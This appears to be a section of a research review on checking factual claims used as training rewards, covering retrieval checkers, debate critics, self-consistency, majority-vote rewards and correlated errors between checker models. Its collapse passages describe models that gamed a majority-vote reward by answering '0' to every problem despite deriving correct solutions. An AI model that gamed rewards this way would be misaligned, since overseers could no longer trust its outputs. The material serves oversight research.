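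On the Wikipedia claims, the decline came from the 65 claims that annotators had labeled "not enough information". With the small stores, which often held nothing on the subject, the checker correctly abstained on 49 of them. With all of Wikipedia it abstained on only 14, because it found related pages and usually treated them as enough to decide the claim. Failing to find evidence doesn't explain the decline, since the checker was right on 101 of the 128 claims with annotated evidence, as many as before. The annotators may have overlooked some evidence, but probably not enough to explain such a large change.

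For training, a checker that guesses when it has no evidence is worse than one that rejects. Suppose search finds the right passage for 60% of a policy's claims, and with that passage the checker accepts 89% of supported claims (t = 0.89) and 33% of unsupported ones (f = 0.33). If it rejects all claims for which it has no passage, its overall rates are t = 0.53 and f = 0.20. Filtering then raises the supported share from 80% to 91.5%, but discards almost half of the supported claims. If the checker instead accepts 70% of the claims for which it has no passage, the overall rates are t = 0.81 and f = 0.48, and the supported share rises only to 87.2%.

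Pavlíček and colleagues tried a version that could request another search, one that planned its questions in advance, and an agent that chose its own searches, but none clearly improved on a single search. The agent used 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of about one, and it sometimes found the complete evidence but left part of it out of the final selection. All of these versions used the same 9B model, so a stronger model might do better.

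### Critics and debate

A developer can also give the checker arguments. In debate, two models argue about an answer and the checker acts as judge. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

Some of the best-known results come from reading tests in which debaters can quote from a passage that the judge can't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped in this setting. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains or none in mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where the weaker judges had all the information. Part of the benefit in the reading tests therefore comes from giving the judge evidence, as a search engine would.

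*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. A stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. The same model, acting as the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy baseline has no critic.

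The table shows the change in macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, when debate replaces consultancy. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts, first in consultancy and then in debate.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Change with debate | Judge verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
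| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the arguments instead of checking them. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so these five pairings can't show whether the critic's advantage, the judge's checking or overall capability matters most. With a simpler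 prompt, the gain for the first pairing was 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same, so f fell and t barely changed. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged, so a single critique is a good substitute for a full debate and takes much less compute.

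The judges that benefited from debate scored within 3 points of the critic. Debate thus made a weaker checker about as reliable as a peer checker, but a developer could have got similar reliability by using the critic's verdicts directly. A separate judge would be more valuable if the critic might be dishonest, which these experiments don't test. The critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, and a judge that relies on them will tend to approve the same solutions.

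Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of the verdicts but didn't train a policy on them. Their tasks were programming problems and colored-grid puzzles, in which a critic can point to an input that makes a program fail and the judge can trace what happens. An objection about a document can work the same way if the critic quotes the sentence that contradicts the answer. But if the critic objects from memory that a battle took place in a different year, a judge without a source has nothing to check the objection against.

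## Agreement among a model's own answers as a substitute for truth

If no source is available, a developer can ask the model the same question several times and compare its answers. The model will usually repeat a fact it has learned, but if it is making up a detail, the answer will often change. A capable model will probably answer Paris every time if asked ten times where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, but it may name six different towns when asked about an obscure engineer. Agreement among answers, or self-consistency, can therefore be used to check facts without documents or a second model.

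### Comparing samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applied this idea to whole passages. The method samples more passages from the same prompt and measures how well they support each sentence of the original. It uses only the text, so it also works for commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists the measures of support the researchers tried, including matching word sequences, comparing answers to questions about the passages, and prompting a language model to judge.

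SelfCheckGPT tested these measures on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Prompting a language model to check each sentence against each sample clearly worked best, but it takes a lot of computation, since a passage of ten sentences with 20 samples requires 200 judgments. The method also scores whole sentences, so unlike FActScore, it can't separate true and false claims within the same sentence.

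### Semantic entropy

Short answers can differ in wording and still agree. "Paris", "in Paris, France" and "he was born in Paris" are the same answer, so a measure of agreement should compare meanings. Semantic entropy does this by sampling several answers and putting two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other. If a share p_k of the answers falls in cluster k, the semantic entropy is

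H = −Σ p_k · log p_k

where the sum runs over all the clusters. Suppose that eight of ten answers mean Paris, one means Lyon and one means New York. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and H is 0.64 with natural logarithms. If the ten answers form clusters of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, H rises to 1.50, and ten different answers give the maximum of 2.30. Ten answers that all mean Paris give 0, however differently they are worded.

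Ten answers that all mean Lyon also have a semantic entropy of 0. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) points out that people now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of error, and that there is no reason to expect one mechanism behind them all. Semantic entropy is meant for confabulations, the arbitrary inventions that change from sample to sample. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the researchers who developed the measure, acknowledged the method's limit in a University of Oxford statement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

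### Training on confidence

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, turned sample agreement into preference pairs. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims and turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A small Llama model answered each question 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the largest cluster. A biography's score was the average over its claims. Any two biographies of the same person with different scores formed a preference pair for DPO, giving up to 45 pairs per person.

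These experiments always used the original 7-billion-parameter Llama as the checker, even when the policy was its successor, Llama 2. The confidence scores therefore came from a peer or a slightly weaker model, although the much stronger GPT-3.5 prepared the questions.

The score measures how consistently the model answers a question, not whether its answers agree with the claim. One biography in the paper gives Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1951. If the model answers 1955 in 19 of its 20 attempts, the largest cluster holds 95% of the answers, so the claim scores 0.95 even though those answers contradict it. Such contradictions should be rare, because a model that consistently answers with the right year seldom writes a different one in a biography. More generally, the score favors biographies that stick to subjects on which the model answers consistently.

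Tian and colleagues compared this confidence score with one based on Wikipedia, using biographies and answers to medical questions. Training with the Wikipedia score led the policy to state more correct facts and fewer incorrect ones, while training with the confidence score fell just short of doing both. In the conference version, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) report error rates 53% lower than those of Llama 2's standard chat model on biographies and 50% lower on medical questions.

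Later methods have been hard to reproduce. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five of them, including FAITH, which uses sample agreement and semantic entropy to estimate whether a model knows an answer. FAITH adds this estimate to the prompt and uses it to adjust the reward. In FAITH's published results, reinforcement learning raised precision by an average of 1.2 percentage points over four datasets. Amatya and colleagues measured a gain of 0.33 points, though they left out one of FAITH's five stages.

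They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with all five methods and tested the results on the same four benchmarks. None of the methods significantly improved on the original model, except in two results on long answers. FAITH lost about 25 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and gave one-word answers when asked for long ones. Semantic entropy may not be the cause, since FAITH also trains on very short reference answers, which teach the policy to be brief.

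Another method, Chen and colleagues' reward for precision, detail and relevance, had produced large gains in the original study. In the reproduction, the precision of biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims per answer fell from 12.1 to 10.9. But this run had only a tenth of the original training, so it doesn't refute the earlier result.

A policy that trains on its own answers can also learn the false ones. Altinisik and colleagues worked with models that question their own first answers. They left false first answers out of the training loss but kept the self-questioning that followed. This requires knowing which answers are false, so the training isn't based on consistency alone.

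### Rewarding the majority

Mathematics problems have short final answers that a program can compare, so a vote can replace the clustering. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. They repeated the vote at every update, so the labels changed along with the model. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, describe two similar methods. TTRL also rewards the majority answer, and EMPO bases its reward on clusters of answers with the same meaning.

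Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on three competitions it hadn't trained on. At best, training roughly doubled its accuracy. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers.

A vote can raise accuracy because the most common answer is right more often than one picked at random. Training makes the model give that answer on its first attempt. For example, the model's answers to two questions might initially be distributed as follows.

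| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 40% | 30% |
| Most common wrong answer | 15% | 45% |
| All other wrong answers | 45% | 25% |
| True answer after long training | 100% | 0% |

On Question 1, the true answer will almost always be the most common one in a large enough sample. Training rewards only that answer, so its share grows until the model always gives it. On Question 2, training rewards the wrong answer in the same way. Average accuracy over the two questions rises from 35% to 50%, but the model can no longer answer Question 2 correctly. More generally, if training makes the model always give the answer that was initially most common for each question, final accuracy equals the share of questions on which that answer was true.

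On Question 1, the vote accepts all of the true answers and none of the false ones (t = 1, f = 0). On Question 2, it accepts none of the true answers and 64% of the false ones (45 of 70). Pooling the two questions gives t = 0.57 and f = 0.35, which makes the vote look useful on both questions.

Measurements on real problems fit this account. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B on majority votes for 20 updates and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. The accuracy of a single answer rose by 23.7 percentage points, while the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose by only 2.6. Training on correct labels instead raised them by 26.2 and 9.9 points. Majority votes therefore produced about 90% of the single-answer gain that correct labels did, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy.

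### Errors that a model repeats

The varied answers to Question 2 are at least a warning, but sometimes a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these self-consistent errors on science and trivia questions, which mostly test factual recall. They took the model's most probable answer (its greedy answer) and sampled 15 more at a moderate temperature. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing, and called all other errors inconsistent.

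They then tested several ways of detecting errors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. To compare the two kinds of error, they built one test set for each, with equal numbers of errors. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models and two question sets. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
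| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Probability of the answer's words | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 86–96% | 75–86% |
| The same probe plus a second model's states | 89–98% | 81–93% |

The low scores for semantic entropy follow largely from the definition of a self-consistent error. Such an error has an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary, so the errors can look more trustworthy than the correct answers and the score can fall below 50%. The declines for the other detectors are more informative, because those detectors don't compare samples. A model that always repeats an error also tends to give it a high probability and to judge it true when asked.

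Tan and colleagues compared Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of errors as models get larger, and self-consistency becomes less useful for checking answers as the model becomes more accurate.

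A second model often doesn't repeat another model's self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The Llama model is five times as large, so its low rate of repeated errors is partly due to its greater knowledge, and a peer of similar size might repeat more of them.

To use the difference, Tan and colleagues had a second model read the question and the first model's answer. They used a probe, a small network trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect, to estimate from the second model's internal states whether the answer was wrong. They combined this estimate with one from a probe of the first model.

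A probe of Qwen2.5-7B's internal states scored 82.5% at detecting the model's self-consistent errors on science questions. Adding a probe of Llama-3.1-70B raised the score to 87.9%. Adding a probe of the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B instead raised it to 84.5%, even though that probe scored only 81.3% alone. A weaker model can therefore help if it makes different errors. But the probes need labeled answers, which a developer relying on agreement alone doesn't have.

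### When every answer becomes "0"

Majority voting can also fail across all questions at once, because a model that gives every problem the same answer always agrees with itself and receives the full reward. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2025 that answering "0" to every mathematics problem would satisfy a majority vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) later reported that Qwen2.5-3B gave every problem the same answer when trained on science problems.

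The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 updates. By update 846, its written reasoning correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but its final answer was "0". It also answered "0" to a question about the maximum speed of a wheel after deriving the right formula. The model could still solve these problems but had stopped using its solutions in its final answers, both of which earned the full reward.

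Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar collapse on their third and largest training set, which had about 17,000 problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about three quarters of what training with correct labels achieved, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Stopping at the peak avoids the collapse, but finding the peak requires some problems with known answers.

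GRPO's normalization makes minority answers less likely to survive. As *JURY-RL* (2026) explains, the push toward the majority answer shrinks as agreement grows, while the penalty for each dissenting answer increases. The usual version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a share m of the answers agree, each of them receives √((1 − m)/m), and each dissenting answer receives −√(m/(1 − m)). With half the answers in agreement, these values are 1 and −1. When 15 of 16 agree, they are 0.26 and −3.87, and the lone dissenting answer receives the −3.87 even if it is correct. Once all 16 agree, every value is zero, so the reward does nothing to move the model away from the shared answer.

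That explains how a model settles on an answer to one question. Training can also lead it to give the same answer to different questions, which *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) attributes to the parameters that all questions share. Rewarding "0" on one problem makes "0" slightly more likely on others, where it can then win votes and be rewarded again. The paper proposes blocking updates through the words of the final answer, so that the reward changes only the reasoning before it.

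The risk of collapse depends on the model's earlier training. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models with extra training in mathematics improved without collapsing when trained on majority votes instead of labels. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. The Llama model before instruction tuning did improve if they first trained it on worked solutions with correct final answers, and it improved most if they also trained it beforehand on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

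### When a wrong majority locks in

On questions such as Question 2, the model doesn't always settle on its initial favorite. In about one in five groups of 16 samples, an answer the model gives 30% of the time outnumbers one it gives 45% of the time. If this happens early, the reward moves the model toward the true answer, which may then become its most common answer.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out how likely such reversals are. They used multiple-choice questions with ten options and had the models answer with a single letter, without written reasoning. In most runs, they trained on one question until one letter had a probability of 95%. In a simplified model where the two leading answers start close together and every answer moves independently, the runner-up wins with probability

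1 − Φ( d / (s√η) )

where d is the initial difference between the two leaders' log-probabilities, η is the effective size of each update, s measures the randomness of the votes and Φ is the normal distribution function. Smaller updates average over more votes before the race is settled, so they favor the initial leader. For example, if the runner-up would win 30% of the time, updates a quarter of the size would reduce this to about 15%.

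In a real network, the probabilities of different answers don't change independently. An update that lowers a third answer's probability usually affects one of the two leading answers more than the other, which can determine which one wins when they are close. Hwang and colleagues measured these connections before training and used them to predict the winning answers. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a statistical model they fitted to the outcomes afterward.

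Some runs continued after an answer had won, and none of the 1,792 settled questions changed its answer again. Before training, the smallest Qwen model had a wrong answer in first place and the true one in second on 113 of 500 questions. An early reversal could correct the model's answers to these questions.

A developer might try to prevent lock-in by rewarding rare answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) study a simplified model of training on one question. They prove that an incentive that treats all answers alike can keep the true answer among the samples but can't move it ahead of a more common wrong one. On 500 mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution among 32 attempts but lowered the accuracy of single answers. Such a bonus is useful if a better checker will choose among the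 answers later.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Wilson and colleagues argue that looking at one question at a time exaggerates the danger of a wrong label. Each of their updates combined 256 mathematics problems, and a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, with the rest coming from the other problems. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

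Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two updates match. It is 1 for updates that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Two updates based on correct labels had a similarity of only 0.61 when they used different problems. An update based on majority votes had a similarity of 0.60 to one based on correct labels, so the wrong votes barely changed the direction. After correction for the choice of problems, the estimated similarity between majority-vote and correct-label updates was close to 1 for all five models tested.

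In the first batch, the most common answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Of 66 hard test problems outside the training set on which the original model's vote was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 updates, about three times as many as new random samples would produce. The two-question example leaves out these corrections because it treats each question as if the model learned it separately.

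The cancellation depends on the errors being unrelated. In a test on a smaller model, randomly reversing 20% of correct labels left the direction of the update intact. Reversing the same share by a rule based on solution length reduced the corrected similarity to 0.29, and reversing 31% this way made the update point slightly away from the correct one. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions and when the same problems recur until their errors accumulate.

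Repeated problems may explain much of the disagreement with the studies of collapse. Wilson and colleagues' main run drew about 5,000 problems from a set of 29,000, so few could have come up more than once. Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 problems, and by update 846 each had come up about 53 times. Hwang and colleagues deliberately reused the same questions. Wilson and colleagues also stopped analyzing their run soon after its answers started becoming more random, so they can't rule out a later collapse.

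Nearly all the evidence for using majority voting as a reward comes from reasoning tasks. Training on one algebra problem can improve a step that another problem needs, so a wrong majority answer to one problem can be corrected by training on others. This happens much less with isolated facts, such as an explorer's birth year. If the model consistently gives the wrong year, majority voting will reward that answer, and training on the other questions in the batch is unlikely to correct it.

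## Checking by a different model, and the errors that models share

When a model gives the same false answer every time, asking it again won't reveal the mistake, but a second model may give the right answer. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) asked two models ten times each who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". The correct answer is Chris Rea. Llama-3-70B named Elkie Brooks, who recorded a later version, nine times and Rea once. Mixtral-8x7B, the weaker model, named Rea all ten times.

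A model probably makes this kind of mistake when its training has linked the wrong name to the song more strongly than the right one. Which link is stronger depends on the training data and on chance during training, and both differ between models. In Tan and colleagues' work, for instance, a Llama model repeated only 9.6% of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors.

### Comparing two models' answers

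Xue and colleagues sample ten answers from the policy and ten from the checker. A small language model estimates how far one answer in each pairing implies the other, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the inconsistency score is 1 minus the average. Llama answered Brooks nine times and Rea once. If the small model made no mistakes, 82 of the 100 pairings among Llama's own answers would match (9 × 9 + 1 × 1), so the score would be 0.18 and the answer would look reliable. Only 10 of the 100 pairings between Llama's answers and Mixtral's would match, for a score of 0.90. The measured scores were 0.183 and 0.922.

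Xue and colleagues trained a neural network on labeled examples to predict errors from all these pairings, to see how much a second model could help. Given only the policy's answers, the network did little better than existing measures such as semantic entropy, so there was almost no room to improve on them with self-consistency alone. Adding a second model's answers clearly helped, in some cases even when that model was weaker than the policy. A simple weighted average of the two inconsistency scores did nearly as well as the network.

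A variant of the method saved computation by consulting the checker only when the policy's self-consistency was moderate. With Llama-3-70B as the checker, this kept 95% of the improvement with 13.5 to 28% fewer calls. But the rule can skip answers like the one about Elkie Brooks, because a model that repeats the same answer has high self-consistency even if the answer is wrong.

Models of similar size can also help detect one another's errors. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's answers were consistent, the other models disagreed with it more if it was wrong. Adding this disagreement to a self-consistency score improved how well the score ranked answers by reliability.

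The gain from using several models can be small, however. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, check each sentence of an answer against sample answers from several models. They tested their system on 847 questions and scored its judgments of whole answers with F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms. The score was 65.1 with several models and 62.0 when all the samples came from one model. Adding weaker models to the original mix gave 64.7, and adding a stronger one gave 64.0. Changing only the number of samples gave scores from 64.5 to 66.7.

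### Cross-model perplexity

Sampling many answers is expensive. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, instead have the checker read the policy's answer once and measure how much each word surprises it. Cross-model perplexity is

CMP = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p_c(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) )

where x is the question, y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the policy's answer, and p_c is the probability that the checker gives to each token after reading everything before it. If the checker gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2. If it gives the answer a probability of 0.01, its perplexity is 100. In one example, Llama-3-8B says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, which flags a likely error. A related measure, cross-model entropy, captures how uncertain the checker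 is at each position, whatever the policy wrote there.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 72.7% over 15 pairs of models, compared with 59.5% for the entropy of the policy's own predictions. The difference was largest for OLMo-7B. Its own entropy had an AUROC of 50.3%, which is no better than guessing, while Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity reached 89.6%.

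A larger capability gap between checker and policy improved detection on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions (correlation 0.63), presumably because a peer is often missing the same facts as the policy. It didn't improve detection on MMLU (0.12). Gorbett and Jana conclude that a peer from a different model family is enough on tasks like MMLU.

Their results are less encouraging for models that are about equally accurate. The checker was at least as accurate as the policy in every pair. In the same-size pairs where the checker's perplexity beat the policy's own entropy on MMLU, the checker was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the policy. Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B each answered 56% of the MMLU questions correctly, and OLMo's perplexity detected Mistral's errors with an AUROC of 58.4%, well below the 72.0% for Mistral's own entropy. When Qwen2.5-7B, which was only one point more accurate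 than Mistral, checked Mistral's answers about TriviaQA passages, its perplexity had an AUROC of 42.1%, which is worse than guessing.

The next table compares several ways to detect errors, using only pairs in which the checker's accuracy was more than 5 points higher than that of the model it checked. The figures are average AUROCs. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passages | TriviaQA from memory | GSM8K |
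|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the checker whether the answer is right | 51.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% | 60.3% |
| Cross-model perplexity | 74.9% | 67.9% | 76.1% | 62.3% |
| Cross-model entropy | 62.8% | 75.9% | 73.7% | 62.1% |
| Comparing the answer with the checker's own | 75.6% | 78.2% | 78.9% | 89.8% |
| Semantic entropy of the policy's answers | 61.1% | 74.7% | 80.4% | 72.8% |

Asking the checker directly for a verdict was almost useless on three of the four tests, although the same checker's own answers exposed many of the errors. Its verdicts often missed mistakes that it had the information to catch. The checkers tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models probably give better verdicts.

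### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

A developer who uses two checkers can reject any claim that either of them rejects. False claims then get through only if both checkers accept them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. Its rate, as a share of all false claims, is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

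where p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' false-acceptance rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. False agreement can never exceed the smaller of the two error rates.

Suppose two checkers judge 1,000 false claims. One accepts 10% of them, and the more accurate one accepts 5%, or 50 claims. The less accurate checker catches a fraction 1 − FA/0.05 of those 50 errors, where FA is the fraction of the 1,000 claims that both checkers accept.

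| Correlation of errors | False claims both accept | Share of the better checker's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 (0.5%) | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 25 (2.5%) | about 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 50 (5%) | 0% |

The formula also applies to a policy and a single checker. Suppose the policy would accept 10% of false claims and writes only claims it accepts. A checker that accepts 5% of false claims in general would also accept 5% of the policy's false claims if the two models' errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the checker would accept about 25% of the policy's false claims.

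### Evidence that models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both miss a multiple-choice question. On a leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with a third for random choices among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

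More accurate models shared more of their errors. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the second leaderboard, a shared company (6.6 points) or a shared architecture (7.6 points) mattered more than high accuracy (5.0 points). Some of the agreement may not reflect shared misconceptions. Test writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right count as sharing an error.

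Kim and colleagues also had models grade others by comparing answers with their own. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. A weaker checker that compares answers this way will therefore tend to underrate the policy.

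*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity with a formula like Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two independent models that are each right on 60% of four-option questions would agree on about 41% of them, 36% because both are right and 5% because they pick the same wrong option. If they actually agree on 65%, their similarity is (0.65 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.4. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

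Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty seemed to explain little of the increase. In a separate test, nine judges graded answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

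A strong model also seems to gain less from a weaker model's labels when the two make similar errors. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, across 15 language tasks. The correlation between error similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after adjustment for the difference in accuracy between the two models. They couldn't vary similarity by itself, so the experiment doesn't establish that it causes the smaller gains.

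A different model is still usually a better checker than the policy itself. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. This held after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were.

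### A different family is not enough

Developers often choose a checker from another company or model family, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Each pair of models judged the same true and false claims from up to five datasets.

When asked directly, the models said yes too readily, and a typical pair jointly accepted 30.2% of the false claims. Raising the threshold for a yes lowered this to 13.3%. The comparison of families used probes, which are small classifiers trained on labeled claims to estimate from a model's internal states whether a claim is true. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, the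 correlation was 0.42 within a family and 0.35 across families, while false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

The formula shows why the benefit is small. The first type of probe accepted about 21% of false claims. At that rate, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the predicted false agreement from 10.4% to 8.7%. Lowering both error rates to 15% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it more, to 6.8%. A developer who switches to a less accurate checker for the sake of diversity can easily end up with more false agreement.

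False agreement varied far more across individual pairs than across the family averages, ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Measuring a particular pair on labeled claims is therefore more useful than checking which companies made the models. The study took its claims from fixed datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

### What contradictions can prove without labels

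Checking for logical consistency can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they pair "61 is below 72" with "61 is above 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if two models each accept both, they must share that error.

Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those pairs, both checkers also accept the true claim, so the developer can be certain of these 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one checker rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their verdicts are consistent and look the same as correct ones. The developer can prove that false agreement is at least 6% but can't tell that it is 10%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the unlabeled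 verdicts can raise this minimum without an added assumption about which claims are true.

In the tests, contradictions accounted for 71 to 98% of the false agreement with the models' direct answers, partly because models that say yes too readily often contradict themselves. With the higher threshold, the range was 30 to 78%. At that threshold, on three of the datasets, 8 to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, but contradictions could prove only 2 to 11% of it false.

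The method works less well on better-trained checkers. A checker trained to answer opposite claims consistently will rarely accept both, but it can still accept the wrong one. The two claims in a pair must also be exact opposites, such as "She was born in 1807" and "She was not born in 1807." If the second claim were "She was born in 1809," both might be false, and a checker that rejected both wouldn't have contradicted itself.

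### Nine judges, two votes

Adding more checkers soon stops helping if they share errors. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is about

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, using three datasets. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A checker makes a similar decision when it compares a claim with a document. In the third, AlphaNLI, the models chose the better of two explanations. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

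On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6.

| Dataset | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Prediction for nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | about 94% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | about 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | about 96% |

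More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual performance and the prediction. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings that lost the vote among human annotators.

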